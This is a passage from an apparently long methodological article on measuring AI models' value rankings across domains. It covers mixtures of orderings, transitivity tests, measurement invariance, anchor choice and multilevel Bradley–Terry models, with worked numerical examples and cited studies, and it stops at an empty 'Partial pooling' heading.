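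Some orderings in a fit may have tiny weights, so simply counting them would be misleading. Chawla and colleagues instead report an effective number, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k)$, where $\pi_k$ is the weight of ordering $k$. It is 2 for two orderings with equal weights and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. The fits allowed at most five orderings.

| AI model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
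|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

*\* The fitting procedure did not converge reliably.*

Human answers to the moral dilemmas gave 2.6, but those came from many different people.

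Extra orderings can always fit the same data more closely, so Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the item pairs at a time and predicted the choices on them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture of orderings did at least as well as a single ordering. It helped most on half-lives and moral dilemmas, and little or not at all on jokes and cities. Predicting hidden pairs is much easier than predicting choices in a domain left out entirely, because the items in the hidden pairs also appear in pairs used for fitting.

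Chawla and colleagues suggest that the orderings come from training text written by millions of people with incompatible values, and from the many annotators whose feedback later shapes a model. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) weakly supports the second source. It found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models generally satisfied transitivity, and that only the versions tuned for chat or instructions violated it.

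### Other explanations for the violations

The factual tasks give reason to doubt that a model with several orderings has several sets of values. Cities have one true order by population, yet fitting OLMo 3 7B's choices between them took the equivalent of 4.9 orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering put Denver, the 19th largest US city, in 41st place, while two other orderings with a combined weight of 41% put it third. Chawla and colleagues attribute these results to confusion about particular items, and the moral results to plural values. But the statistics look the same in both cases, and confusion about how dangerous a drug is could produce the same pattern in medical dilemmas.

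Failing the test doesn't rule out a single ordering either. Chawla and colleagues write that all models with noisy scores satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but a model can violate it if some scores are noisier than others. Thurstonian models, including the kind used in *Utility Engineering*, only have to satisfy the moderate version, as He and Natenzon prove. Suppose safety has an average score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, because its scenarios range from bruises to deaths. Honesty and autonomy average 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives 60% for safety over honesty, 92% for honesty over autonomy and 77% for safety over autonomy. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 92% for the last pair, so this model fails the test even though its average scores put the three values in a single order.

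People show the same pattern when there is only one correct order. In a 1969 experiment that He and Natenzon describe, people had to pick the larger of two rectangles. They were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when they weren't, although the difference in area was the same.

Noise can also be correlated across items. For example, whatever makes a model more protective of a child in one answer may also make it more protective of a pregnant woman. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish correlated noise from a mixture. Violations of *moderate* transitivity would be better evidence against a single ordering, because normally distributed noise can't produce them, even if it is unequal or correlated.

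The fit for Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas needed only one ordering, which favored protecting children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The choices still had more violations than the test allows. This was true of all eight fits that needed only one ordering, so something other than a mixture of orderings probably causes at least some of the violations.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea of a mixture more generally. Five models, with reasoning turned off, judged which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of estimating it from repeated samples. Across the five models, six levels of severity and two option orders gave 60 sets of choices.

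Only 36 of the 60 sets satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and only 13 were consistent with *any* mixture of orderings. A mixture of Bradley–Terry orderings is a special case, so the formula that Chawla and colleagues use couldn't have reproduced the other 47 sets exactly. It might still have come close, since even a small deviation can make a set fail the test. Position bias may explain many of the failures, since swapping the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases.

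Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to follow a single ordering, but these orderings matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can also create a cycle. Suppose that with one wording a model chooses safety over honesty 90% of the time, honesty over autonomy 60% and safety over autonomy 90%. With another wording, the figures are 20%, 90% and 0%. Each wording fits a single ordering, but the averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so the model appears to prefer safety to honesty, honesty to autonomy, and autonomy to safety. Evaluators should therefore run the check separately for each wording and option order before pooling the results.

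### When a mixture looks like a domain effect

Suppose a model has two value orderings, and neither changes from one domain to another. Safety outscores autonomy by 2 in the first, and autonomy outscores safety by 2 in the second. The model uses the first ordering in 80% of medical dilemmas but only 30% of business dilemmas. It will then choose safety over autonomy 73% of the time in medicine and 35% in business. An evaluator who fits one ranking per domain will report that the two values swap places, although the domains differ only in how often the model uses each ordering.

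The 35% still accurately describes the model's choices in business, and it may be all a business customer needs. The explanation matters when something changes the proportions. If clinical language triggers the first ordering, a company that sells medical equipment may find the model choosing safety much more often than the business scores predict.

Running the single-ordering test within each domain and then on all domains together can help distinguish domain-specific orderings from a mixture of orderings. If each domain has its own single ordering, the choices should pass within each domain but may fail when pooled. With a mixture, they can also fail within a domain, unless one ordering dominates there.

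If a model mixes two orderings, we can also make a precise prediction about a third domain. Suppose the model uses the first ordering in 55% of advice dilemmas, halfway between its rates of use in medicine and business. Every pairwise rate in advice must then be halfway between the medical and business rates for that pair, which gives 54% for safety over autonomy. A true domain effect doesn't have this restriction, and could raise the priority of autonomy in advice without affecting the other values.

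Evaluators can test this formally by comparing how well shared orderings and separate rankings predict hidden pairs. For ten values and seven domains, two shared orderings with a separate weight in each domain need 25 free parameters, ignoring the coin-toss terms, while a separate ranking in each domain needs 63. If the shared orderings predict the hidden pairs as well as the separate rankings do, the domains probably differ mostly in how often the AI model uses each ordering. An experiment would be more convincing. The evaluator could rewrite medical dilemmas in the language of a business memo, keeping the facts and stakes the same, and see whether the choices shift towards the business pattern.

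However, fitting a mixture of orderings requires many pairs. Chawla and colleagues had 1,225 per task, while ten values form only 45. Within one domain, a mixture of two orderings has 19 free numbers, again ignoring coin tosses, and a mixture of five has 49, more than 45 pairwise rates can determine. With four values, even two orderings are too many, because the mixture has seven free numbers and there are only six pairs.

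### One ordering, several or none

A single ordering is usually the best starting point, and a statistically significant violation isn't enough reason to abandon it. If the excess shortfall is two or three percentage points and a mixture doesn't predict hidden pairs any better, the ordering is probably good enough for comparing domains. Values with nearly equal scores should count as tied, since small violations could easily reverse their order.

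A mixture of orderings is worth the added complexity if it predicts hidden pairs clearly better than a single ordering and if separate halves of the scenarios produce similar orderings. The evaluator would then compare the orderings and their weights across domains, instead of a single score per value.

If neither approach works, the evaluator can report the pairwise rates without a ranking. These rates are harder to summarise, but they don't need an anchor. A bank that only wants to know how often a model puts honesty above efficiency in lending decisions may find that one rate and its confidence interval more useful than a ranking of all ten values. The evaluator can also model the cycles explicitly, as Singh and Davidov (2024) do in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*. Chawla and colleagues adapted that work for their test.

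## Testing whether scenarios measure the same priorities in every domain

Once a single ordering fits the choices within each domain, the evaluator has to explain why the orderings differ between domains. In the four-value example, autonomy ranks second in medicine and last in business. The AI model may give autonomy more weight in medicine, or the medical dilemmas may have more autonomy at stake. Tests of measurement invariance were designed for a similar problem with questionnaires, and they need some adapting before they apply to an AI model's choices.

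### What each level of invariance allows

Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, explain the standard approach with a survey about immigration. Each answer $y$ depends on an attitude that nobody can observe directly:

$$y = \nu + \lambda \eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the person's attitude and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The *loading* $\lambda$ is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit, and the *intercept* $\nu$ is the expected answer when the attitude is zero. Suppose Germans and Americans rate whether their country should welcome immigrants. If the word for "welcome" sounds warmer in German, Germans will agree more than Americans who have the same attitude, and the intercepts will differ. If the German question is vague, the answers will follow the attitude less closely, and the loadings will differ.

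For paired choices, a similar equation gives the log-odds that the AI model picks value $i$ over value $j$ in scenario $s$ and domain $d$:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a_d\,(u_{id} - u_{jd}) + b_{sd}$$

The scores $u_{id}$ and $u_{jd}$ are the model's priorities in that domain. The scale $a_d$ corresponds to a loading. If two scores differ by 1, the model has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring value when $a_d$ is 1, and a 62% chance when it is 0.5. The *lean* $b_{sd}$ corresponds to an intercept. It is the part of the log-odds that comes from the scenario itself, for instance because the story makes one option sound reckless.

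| Level of invariance | Questionnaire | Paired choices |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same trait | The same values explain the choices |
| Metric | Loadings are also equal | The same score difference also moves choices equally |
| Scalar | Intercepts are also equal | No scenario has its own unexplained lean |
| Partial | Some loadings or intercepts differ | Some scenarios lean, but the rest don't |

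Configural invariance alone doesn't permit any numerical comparison. Metric invariance lets researchers compare how strongly the trait relates to something else, such as whether age predicts attitudes to immigration equally well in both countries. With it, an AI evaluator could compare how much raising the stakes increases the priority of safety in medicine and in business. Without it, scores in the two domains would effectively be in different units, as *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* explains for questionnaires.

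Comparing averages requires scalar invariance. For AI models, this includes the comparison evaluators usually care about most, whether a value scores higher in one domain than in another. Under partial invariance, researchers can still compare averages by letting the parameters of the deviant questions differ between groups and using the other questions to link the groups.

### A changed ranking can be real

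A model's priorities can differ between domains even when measurement invariance holds. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, invariance makes scores comparable, but not necessarily equal. Scenarios that satisfy it can therefore show that a model gives autonomy more weight in medicine than in other domains. Invariance fails only if the same priority would lead to different choices in different domains.

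We often can't tell these cases apart from the choices alone, because the equation contains only the sum of the score gap and the lean. For example, safety's lead of 2.1 over autonomy in business could be a true lead of 1.1 plus a lean of 1 caused by unusually high stakes in every scenario.

*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (Padgett, 2026) faces the same problem with a survey question about happiness. Indonesians gave higher answers than people in most other countries. They may be happier, or they may just tend to give higher answers to such questions, and we can't tell which from a single question.

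Well-matched scenarios can avoid this problem. If the knee surgery story favors one choice, it should do so about equally in the hospital and warehouse versions. That bias then cancels out when the evaluator compares the two, leaving the difference in priorities.

### Running the test

Psychologists usually start with a model in which everything can differ between groups, then add restrictions. For paired choices, it is easier to start with the simplest model and relax it.

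1. *Shared scores.* One set of scores applies in every domain. Four values need three free numbers, because the scores sum to zero.
2. *Shared scores with a domain-specific scale.* The order and relative spacing of the values stay the same, but choices can be more decisive in some domains. With three domains this adds two numbers, since one domain's scale is fixed at 1.
3. *Domain-specific scores.* Each domain has its own three numbers, nine in total. The scales return to 1, because doubling a domain's scale and halving its scores would predict the same choices.

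A likelihood-ratio test compares any two of these models. The likelihood is the probability that a fitted model assigns to the choices the evaluator observed, and the test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the simpler model is correct and the sample is reasonably large, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution. Its degrees of freedom equal the number of extra free parameters in the more complex model. Comparing shared scores with domain-specific scores gives 9 − 3 = 6 degrees of freedom, so a value above 12.6 is significant at the 5% level.

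Suppose the evaluator has 50 independent choices for each of the six value pairs in each domain, 900 in total, in proportions that match the example's scores. The statistic is then about 65, so a single set of scores clearly doesn't fit. Giving each domain its own scale accounts for only about 5 of those points, less than the 6.0 needed for significance with two degrees of freedom. The domains therefore differ mostly in how the values are ordered and spaced, rather than in how decisive the choices are.

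If the scale had explained nearly everything, the ranking would hold across domains, but choices would be closer to 50–50 in some of them. That could mean weaker priorities, milder dilemmas or noisier answers in those domains. These explanations predict the same choices, so the evaluator would again need matched scenarios to distinguish them.

A test of shared scores will fail if priorities really change between domains, even if the scenarios measure them in the same way. Rejecting shared scores is therefore not enough to reject measurement invariance. In the questionnaire version of the test, the researcher lets each group's average attitude differ and checks whether the questions work the same way in each group.

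The choices also have to be independent, so they should come from different scenarios rather than repeated runs of one. It helps to check how the statistic changes when the evaluator resamples whole scenarios instead of individual answers.

### Finding scenarios that deviate

Scores can fit well overall even when they fit individual scenarios poorly. In the example, the medical scores predict that the model will choose safety over autonomy 52.5% of the time. Suppose that five medical scenarios test this pair, and the model chooses safety 42% of the time in four of them and 95% of the time in the fifth. The average is 52.6%, almost exactly as predicted, but the prediction is wrong by at least 10 percentage points in every scenario. Without the fifth scenario, the average would be 42%, and the model would appear to favour autonomy.

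To find such cases, the evaluator can give one scenario at a time its own lean and test whether the fit improves. Logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a choice, works well for this. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) includes an iterative version among the standard methods for questionnaires. Deviant scenarios distort the scores used to judge the others, so the evaluator sets aside the flagged scenarios, fits the scores again and repeats the check until the list of flagged scenarios stops changing.

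Testing many scenarios also produces false alarms. At a 5% significance level, tests of 1,575 scenarios would flag about 79 even if none had a lean, so the threshold needs a correction for multiple tests. Dilemmas about the same two values always vary somewhat, so a scenario should count as deviant only if it stands out from that ordinary variation.

Matched scenarios let the evaluator test for differential item functioning more directly. A story that pushes answers towards safety by the same amount in every domain does little harm to comparisons between domains, but one that does so in the hospital version and not in the warehouse version distorts them.

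A flagged scenario may still be worth keeping. If the fifth medical scenario is about a patient who can't legally refuse treatment, the model may be responding to a legal duty that has no equivalent in the other four. The evaluator should probably remove that scenario to isolate the effect of the subject area, but keep it if the test is meant to represent real hospital cases.

This method can only find scenarios that differ from the rest. If all five scenarios leaned towards safety by the same amount, none of them would stand out, and the lean would become part of the safety score.

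### Choosing an anchor

Even if the evaluator could rule out leans, they still couldn't tell which value had changed, because only the gaps between scores are meaningful. Padgett describes the two usual ways to fix the zero point, setting one reference point to zero or making the scores sum to zero. The choice affects what the evaluator concludes about each value.

This table shows how each score changes from business to medicine. The first column of numbers uses scores that sum to zero, and each of the other columns assumes that one value has stayed the same.

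| Value | Centred at zero | Honesty as anchor | Safety as anchor | Efficiency as anchor | Autonomy as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | −2.0 |
| Honesty | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −1.8 |
| Autonomy | +1.5 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +2.2 | 0 |
| Efficiency | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | −2.2 |

Autonomy rises by 1.5 when the scores are centred at zero, but by 1.8 when honesty is the anchor. Centring understates the change because autonomy's own rise pulls up the average. Safety falls by 0.2 if honesty stayed the same but rises by 0.2 if efficiency did, so even the direction of its change depends on the anchor.

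The last column describes a very different model, in which autonomy hasn't changed and the other three values have each dropped by about 2. The choices can't rule this out. It seems less plausible because three values would have to fall by nearly the same amount, but something like it could happen if the business dilemmas had higher stakes for everything except autonomy.

Some conclusions don't depend on the anchor. For example, safety's lead over autonomy shrinks by 2.0 in every column. An evaluator can report changes in the gaps between pairs of values without choosing an anchor, and add claims about individual values only if they hold under every plausible anchor. Here, the evaluator could report that autonomy gains a lot relative to the other values, but not that safety loses weight in medicine, because that claim depends on the anchor.

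It is better to choose the anchor before looking at the results, based on which value has the best-matched scenarios, than to pick the value whose score changes least. Those changes depend on the anchor, so using them to choose it is circular. The evaluator could also add an option that means roughly the same thing everywhere, such as a one-day delay or a $100 loss, and compare each value against it. Even $100 may matter less in a business deal than between friends, so it would be worth trying several such options.

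### When exact invariance fails

With enough data, a test will almost always reject exact invariance. Suppose that a model chooses safety over autonomy 79% of the time in one domain and 77% in another. With 500 independent choices per domain, this difference could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 per domain, it is highly significant (p < 0.001), although hardly anyone would choose a different AI model because of it. Evaluators can easily collect large samples from language models, so they will run into this problem often.

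Psychologists have the same problem with large surveys, and many rely on fit indices instead. One is the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better a model fits than a baseline in which answers to different questions are unrelated. Leitgöb and colleagues give the usual rule of thumb, which is that researchers can accept a stricter level of invariance if the CFI drops by no more than about 0.01.

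This rule doesn't apply to a single AI model's paired choices, because the CFI depends on correlations between questions across many respondents. An evaluator could build a similar index, with a coin toss for every pair as the baseline, but there would be no reason to expect 0.01 to be the right cut-off. The result would also depend on which values the evaluator included, because a few lopsided pairs would make the baseline very easy to beat.

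A tolerance stated in terms of choices is easier to justify. For the survey question about happiness, Padgett treats a difference as meaningful if it would move a probability from 50% to 60% or more, a change of at least about 0.4 in log-odds. The evaluator could set a similar limit in advance and check whether the confidence interval for each change in a gap falls inside it. A change of 0.1 would then count as negligible even if statistically significant, and a small study with wide intervals would be inconclusive rather than evidence of invariance.

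Two newer methods don't assume that parameters are exactly equal across groups. *Bayesian approximate invariance* assumes that there are many small differences and typically represents them with a narrow bell curve around zero. The *alignment method* assumes that most parameters are nearly the same across groups and a few differ substantially, and it finds the comparison that comes closest to this pattern.

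The assumption also matters a lot for the value scores. If the evaluator picks the zero point that minimises the sum of *squared* changes, which favours many small differences, the result is the centred column, where autonomy rises by 1.5 and the other values fall by 0.3 to 0.7. Alignment typically uses something close to the *square root* of each change, which favours a few large differences. The result is then the column with safety as the anchor, where autonomy rises by 2.0 and no other value changes by more than 0.2.

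Both answers fit the choices equally well. Alignment finds the simplest story about what changed, but four values are far too few to show whether changes in priorities are usually concentrated or spread out. These methods are therefore most useful as a check on whether a conclusion survives a different assumption. (Estimating domain deviations as random effects, as multilevel models do, makes an assumption much like the bell curve.)

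### Is invariance necessary at all?

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes* that psychologists worry too much about invariance, and that measures often fail invariance tests for arithmetic reasons. If nearly everyone in a country gives every question the lowest possible rating, the answers can't vary much, and the correlations between questions will differ from those in other countries even if everybody understood the questions the same way. Welzel and colleagues also found that failing the tests made little difference to how the measures related to other variables.

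Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. One disagreement is about whether value measures are *reflective* or *formative*. In a reflective model, an underlying value causes the answers, so they should be correlated, whereas in a formative model the score is just a combination of the answers, like a price index, and they don't have to be correlated. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues treat value measures as formative without enough theoretical justification, and without discussing how much harder this makes them to validate.

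A separate reply, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, accepts that the standard tests can mislead when the data violate their assumptions, but argues that a measure can have all the expected correlations with other variables and still be biased. It supports this with simulations and survey data. In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert stand by their position and offer a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on scales with fixed endpoints produce non-invariance.

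*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) takes the criticism further. It traces invariance testing to concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, for example for jobs or university places, where group differences are a nuisance to remove. Researchers who study cultures may want to measure those differences. Its example is a questionnaire given in 30 countries about whether people see their society as fair. Alignment shrank the standard deviation of the country scores from 0.70 to 0.14, and the aligned scores correlated less strongly with social mobility and quality of government than the raw scores did.

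The problem with fixed endpoints also affects paired choices, but it is milder because log-odds have no upper limit. A model that chooses safety 98% of the time has log-odds of 3.9, and one that chooses it 99.5% of the time has log-odds of 5.3. With 50 choices each, the two would often look identical. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about comparing domains in which the model nearly always chooses the same value.

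Whether an evaluator needs invariance depends mostly on the claim. A bank that wants to predict a model's lending decisions can test the predictions directly, and they may be accurate even if the scenarios are biased. But an evaluator who claims that a model gives more weight to autonomy in medicine than in other domains needs invariance, to show that the difference comes from the model's priorities and not from the scenarios. Accurate predictions can't show this, because they can also result from a hidden bias, such as the preference for inaction discussed earlier.

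### What researchers have tested on language models

The best-known application to language models compared them with people. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave two personality questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Both questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, and contain pairs of opposite statements. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted" should disagree with "I am introverted".

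The models often agreed with both. On a measure of this tendency that averages about zero for people, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, far outside the normal range in a sample of about a million people. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of the sample, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Sühr and colleagues then had the models answer the second questionnaire while playing 100 different characters, to see whether the answers would vary along the same five dimensions as people's do. They didn't for any of the three models. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, the CFI was 0.90 for people and no higher than 0.61 for any model. The human data also fell short of the usual minimum of 0.95, but by much less.

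The models therefore failed at the configural level, so Sühr and colleagues couldn't test whether loadings and intercepts were equal. An analysis that relied on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of whether answers to related questions agree, could easily have missed this failure, because alpha was at least 0.90 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people.

In a later paper, *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues give the example of a statement about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 for people and 0.25 for GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait explains 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's. The paper also warns against assuming that a test works the same way for different AI models.

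These results are good evidence against reading an AI model's answers to a human questionnaire as a human-like personality profile. They are weaker evidence about value dilemmas, because the models are old, the questions ask for self-descriptions instead of choices, and the variation came from role-playing or repeated runs. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) avoided factor analysis in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* for that last reason, since it isn't clear what a proper sample of language models would be. They compared 13 models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores didn't predict the behaviour, and for sexism and racism the correlations were strongly negative.

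*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) comes closer to the test that value researchers need. It examines whether individual exam questions work the same way when translated into different languages. The study used a set of maths problems in 11 languages and a general-knowledge exam in seven, each answered by just over 100 language models.

Some languages are harder for the models overall, so Dhar and colleagues needed anchor questions to compare the others against. For each language, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English. On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the exam questions showed significant differential item functioning. Swahili had the highest rate on the exam, at 69%. Some anchors may have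 looked stable partly by chance, because they were chosen from the same data.

Dhar and colleagues found that a question's difficulty, which is similar to a scenario's lean, was the most stable property they measured. How sharply a question separated strong models from weak ones, which corresponds to a loading, varied much more between languages. Overall difficulty rankings were still positively correlated for every pair of languages, so a decent correlation between domains wouldn't show that individual value scenarios behave consistently either.

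The personality studies compare people with AI models, and Dhar and colleagues compare languages on questions with right and wrong answers, so neither line of research compares value domains. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) does vary the topic of value-laden scenarios. It found that the order of 20 language models on each of two cultural dimensions stayed roughly the same, even when their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. But that order could stay the same even if each model's own ranking of values changed from one topic to the next.

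Evaluators could adapt Dhar and colleagues' design by giving many AI models the same matched dilemmas, varying the domain instead of the language. The anchor would be harder to justify because no answer key can confirm that a fall in a warehouse and a fall in a hospital put the same amount of safety at stake, whereas a maths problem has the same correct answer in Swahili as in English.

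## Splitting the variance between a global ordering and domain effects with multilevel models

Once the scenarios are comparable across domains, an evaluator can use a *multilevel model*, also called a hierarchical model, to measure how much of an AI model's value ranking is the same everywhere. The multilevel model estimates both a global ordering and how far values typically depart from it in individual domains. It is a compromise between fitting each domain separately, which treats the rankings as unrelated, and fitting all the choices together, which treats them as identical.

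### The model term by term

The multilevel version of the Bradley–Terry model gives the log-odds that the AI model picks value $i$ over value $j$ in scenario $s$ and domain $d$:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = (g_i - g_j) + (\delta_{id} - \delta_{jd}) + b_s + c\,x$$

The example column below uses the scores from the four-value example. The dilemma is set in the business domain and pits safety ($i$) against autonomy ($j$), with the safe option shown second.

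| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $g_i - g_j$ | Difference between the global scores | 1.0 − (−0.3) = 1.3 |
| $\delta_{id} - \delta_{jd}$ | Difference between the domain deviations | 0.1 − (−0.7) = 0.8 |
| $b_s$ | The scenario's own lean towards $i$ | −0.5 |
| $c\,x$ | Effect of option order, where $x$ is 1 if $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 |

The terms add up to 1.4, so the model should choose safety 80% of the time in this dilemma. The average over all business dilemmas of this kind would be close to the 89% calculated earlier from the scores alone.

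The equation uses the same quantities as the separate rankings in the invariance test, but the multilevel model also assumes that the deviations all come from one distribution, usually a normal distribution centred on zero. The model estimates the variance of this distribution from the data, and that variance measures the size of the domain effects. The scenario effects have a separate normal distribution.

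*Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) describes a free R package that fits models like this one. Its version, taken from Böckenholt (2001), is for studies in which each person makes many comparisons, and it gives each person their own deviation from each item's average score. An evaluator only has to replace people with domains.

The order effect is usually small but not negligible. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) had AI judges compare answers from other AI systems, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. For two evenly matched options, that corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.17.

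The model needs constraints because different combinations of these terms can give the same predictions. For example, adding 1 to autonomy's global score and subtracting 1 from its deviation in every domain would change no predictions. Each value's deviations therefore have to average zero across domains. The global scores also have to sum to zero, as do the deviations within each domain, because only gaps between values affect choices. The scenario effects have to average zero for each pair of values in each domain. This last constraint is an assumption about how the scenarios were matched, and the choices can't confirm it, just as they can't confirm an anchor.

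Bayesian software often imposes these constraints only loosely, by treating scores near zero as more plausible in advance. The interval for each score can then be wide even when the gaps between scores are fairly certain, because all the scores can move up or down together without changing the gaps. When Mattos and Ramos analysed people's preferences among five brands of frozen pizza, the 95% interval for every brand's score was more than five units wide. Yet it was fairly certain that the Kroger brand came last, with an average rank of 4.84 out of 5. Evaluators should therefore report intervals for the gaps between values.

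### Two versions of the global share

The *global share* is the fraction of the variance in value scores that belongs to the global ordering. If we treat the scores in the four-value example as error-free, we can calculate it by hand. The squared global scores, counted once for each of the three domains, add up to

$$3 \times (1.0^2 + 0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 1.2^2) = 8.34$$

The twelve squared domain deviations add up to 1.72. The total is 10.06, and 83% of it is global.

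This figure is accurate for medicine, business and advice, but too high for other domains. The global scores are averages of three domains, so they partly reflect the peculiarities of those three. An AI model with no global ordering, whose scores were unrelated across domains, would still get about 33% on this measure, because three random numbers rarely average exactly zero.

To estimate the share for a wider population of domains, we first divide each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom. There are 3 for the values and 6 for the deviations, which gives 2.78 and 0.29. The 0.29 is the variance of the domain deviations. The 2.78 contains three times the variance of the global ordering plus the 0.29, so the global variance is

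$$\frac{2.78 - 0.29}{3} = 0.83$$

and the global share is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.29), or 74%. This is also roughly the correlation to expect between the value scores in two randomly chosen domains. In the example, the correlation is 0.52 between medicine and business, 0.80 between medicine and advice, and 0.90 between business and advice, and the average is 0.74.

The 83% is the relevant figure for a company that will use the model only in these three domains, and the 74% is for anyone who wants to know about other domains. *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) makes a similar distinction between *finite-population* variance, which describes the groups in the data, and *superpopulation* variance, which describes the uncertainty about a new group. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"* objects that the finite-population version is rarely of interest. Even someone with data on all 50 US states may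 be looking for a general law, and would then treat the states as a sample from a larger hypothetical population. Claims about an AI model's value priorities are usually meant to apply beyond the domains tested, so 74% is the better headline figure.

Both figures depend heavily on which values the evaluator includes. Efficiency ranks last or second to last in every domain of the example, which makes the global ordering look strong. Without efficiency, the 83% would fall to 65% and the 74% to 48%, although the model's choices between the other three values would not change. Global shares from studies with different sets of values are therefore not comparable.

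The share also doesn't show which values' priorities vary. Autonomy accounts for 1.14 of the 1.72, or two-thirds of the variation between domains, while honesty accounts for only 0.06. An evaluator could reasonably say that honesty's priority is stable and autonomy's isn't, which is more useful than a single percentage.

Even at 74%, the order of two values can reverse in a new domain. With a domain variance of 0.29, the gap between two values varies across domains with a standard deviation of about 0.76. The global gap between safety and autonomy is 1.3, so in a new domain the gap could easily be anywhere from −0.2 to 2.8, and the model might choose safety over autonomy anywhere from 45% to 94% of the time.

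### Removing the noise from scenarios

Real scores contain errors, mostly because each domain has a limited number of scenarios, and these errors look like domain effects. Suppose that scenario noise has a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier design calculation, and that each value appears in 20 scenarios per domain. Each score then has an error variance of 2²/20 = 0.20. Without a correction, the evaluator would estimate the variance of the domain deviations as 0.49 instead of 0.29, and the estimated global share would fall from 74% to 63% only because the test was short.

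*Analysis of variance* describes the standard correction, which is to estimate the noise first, subtract it from the level above, and continue upwards. If a subtraction gives a negative variance, the analyst replaces it with zero. Multilevel models do all of this in one step and can also handle unbalanced data.

The noise estimate has to come from different scenarios in the same domain. Repeating one scenario measures only how much the AI model's answers vary from run to run, and it can fail to measure even that. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated calls initially returned a stored copy of the first answer because the service handling the calls was saving responses. An evaluator who missed this would have concluded that run-to-run noise was zero.

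Moral choices can vary more between scenarios than between people. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 132 people about 20 dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule, such as smuggling medicine for someone who is ill. They fitted a multilevel model with separate effects for people and scenarios. In log-odds, the standard deviation was 1.25 between scenarios and 0.55 between people, so scenarios contributed about five times as much variance. From a baseline of 50%, an increase of one standard deviation in the scenario effect would raise the rate of rule-breaking to 78%, compared with 63% for the same increase in the person effect.

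The variation between scenarios was also larger than the effects the study was designed to measure. Spelling out the consequences, adding emotional detail or making the victim a relative shifted people's choices by 0.44 to 0.68 in log-odds. These are human data, and the researchers chose ambiguous dilemmas, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to language models. But the results for the 22 language models in the same study give no reason to expect less variation. Most of the models strongly favoured one option in some scenarios and the other in others, with few scenarios in between. A bell curve may describe such effects poorly, which is another reason to resample whole scenarios.

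Scenario noise can also make priorities look weaker than they are. When two values' scores differ by 1, scenario effects with a standard deviation of 1.25 lower the average rate of choosing the higher value from 73% to about 69%, because strong scenario effects push the rates towards 0% or 100%, where the difference in scores changes them less. A domain with unusually varied scenarios will therefore seem to have weaker priorities unless the multilevel model includes a scenario effect.

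### Partial pooling

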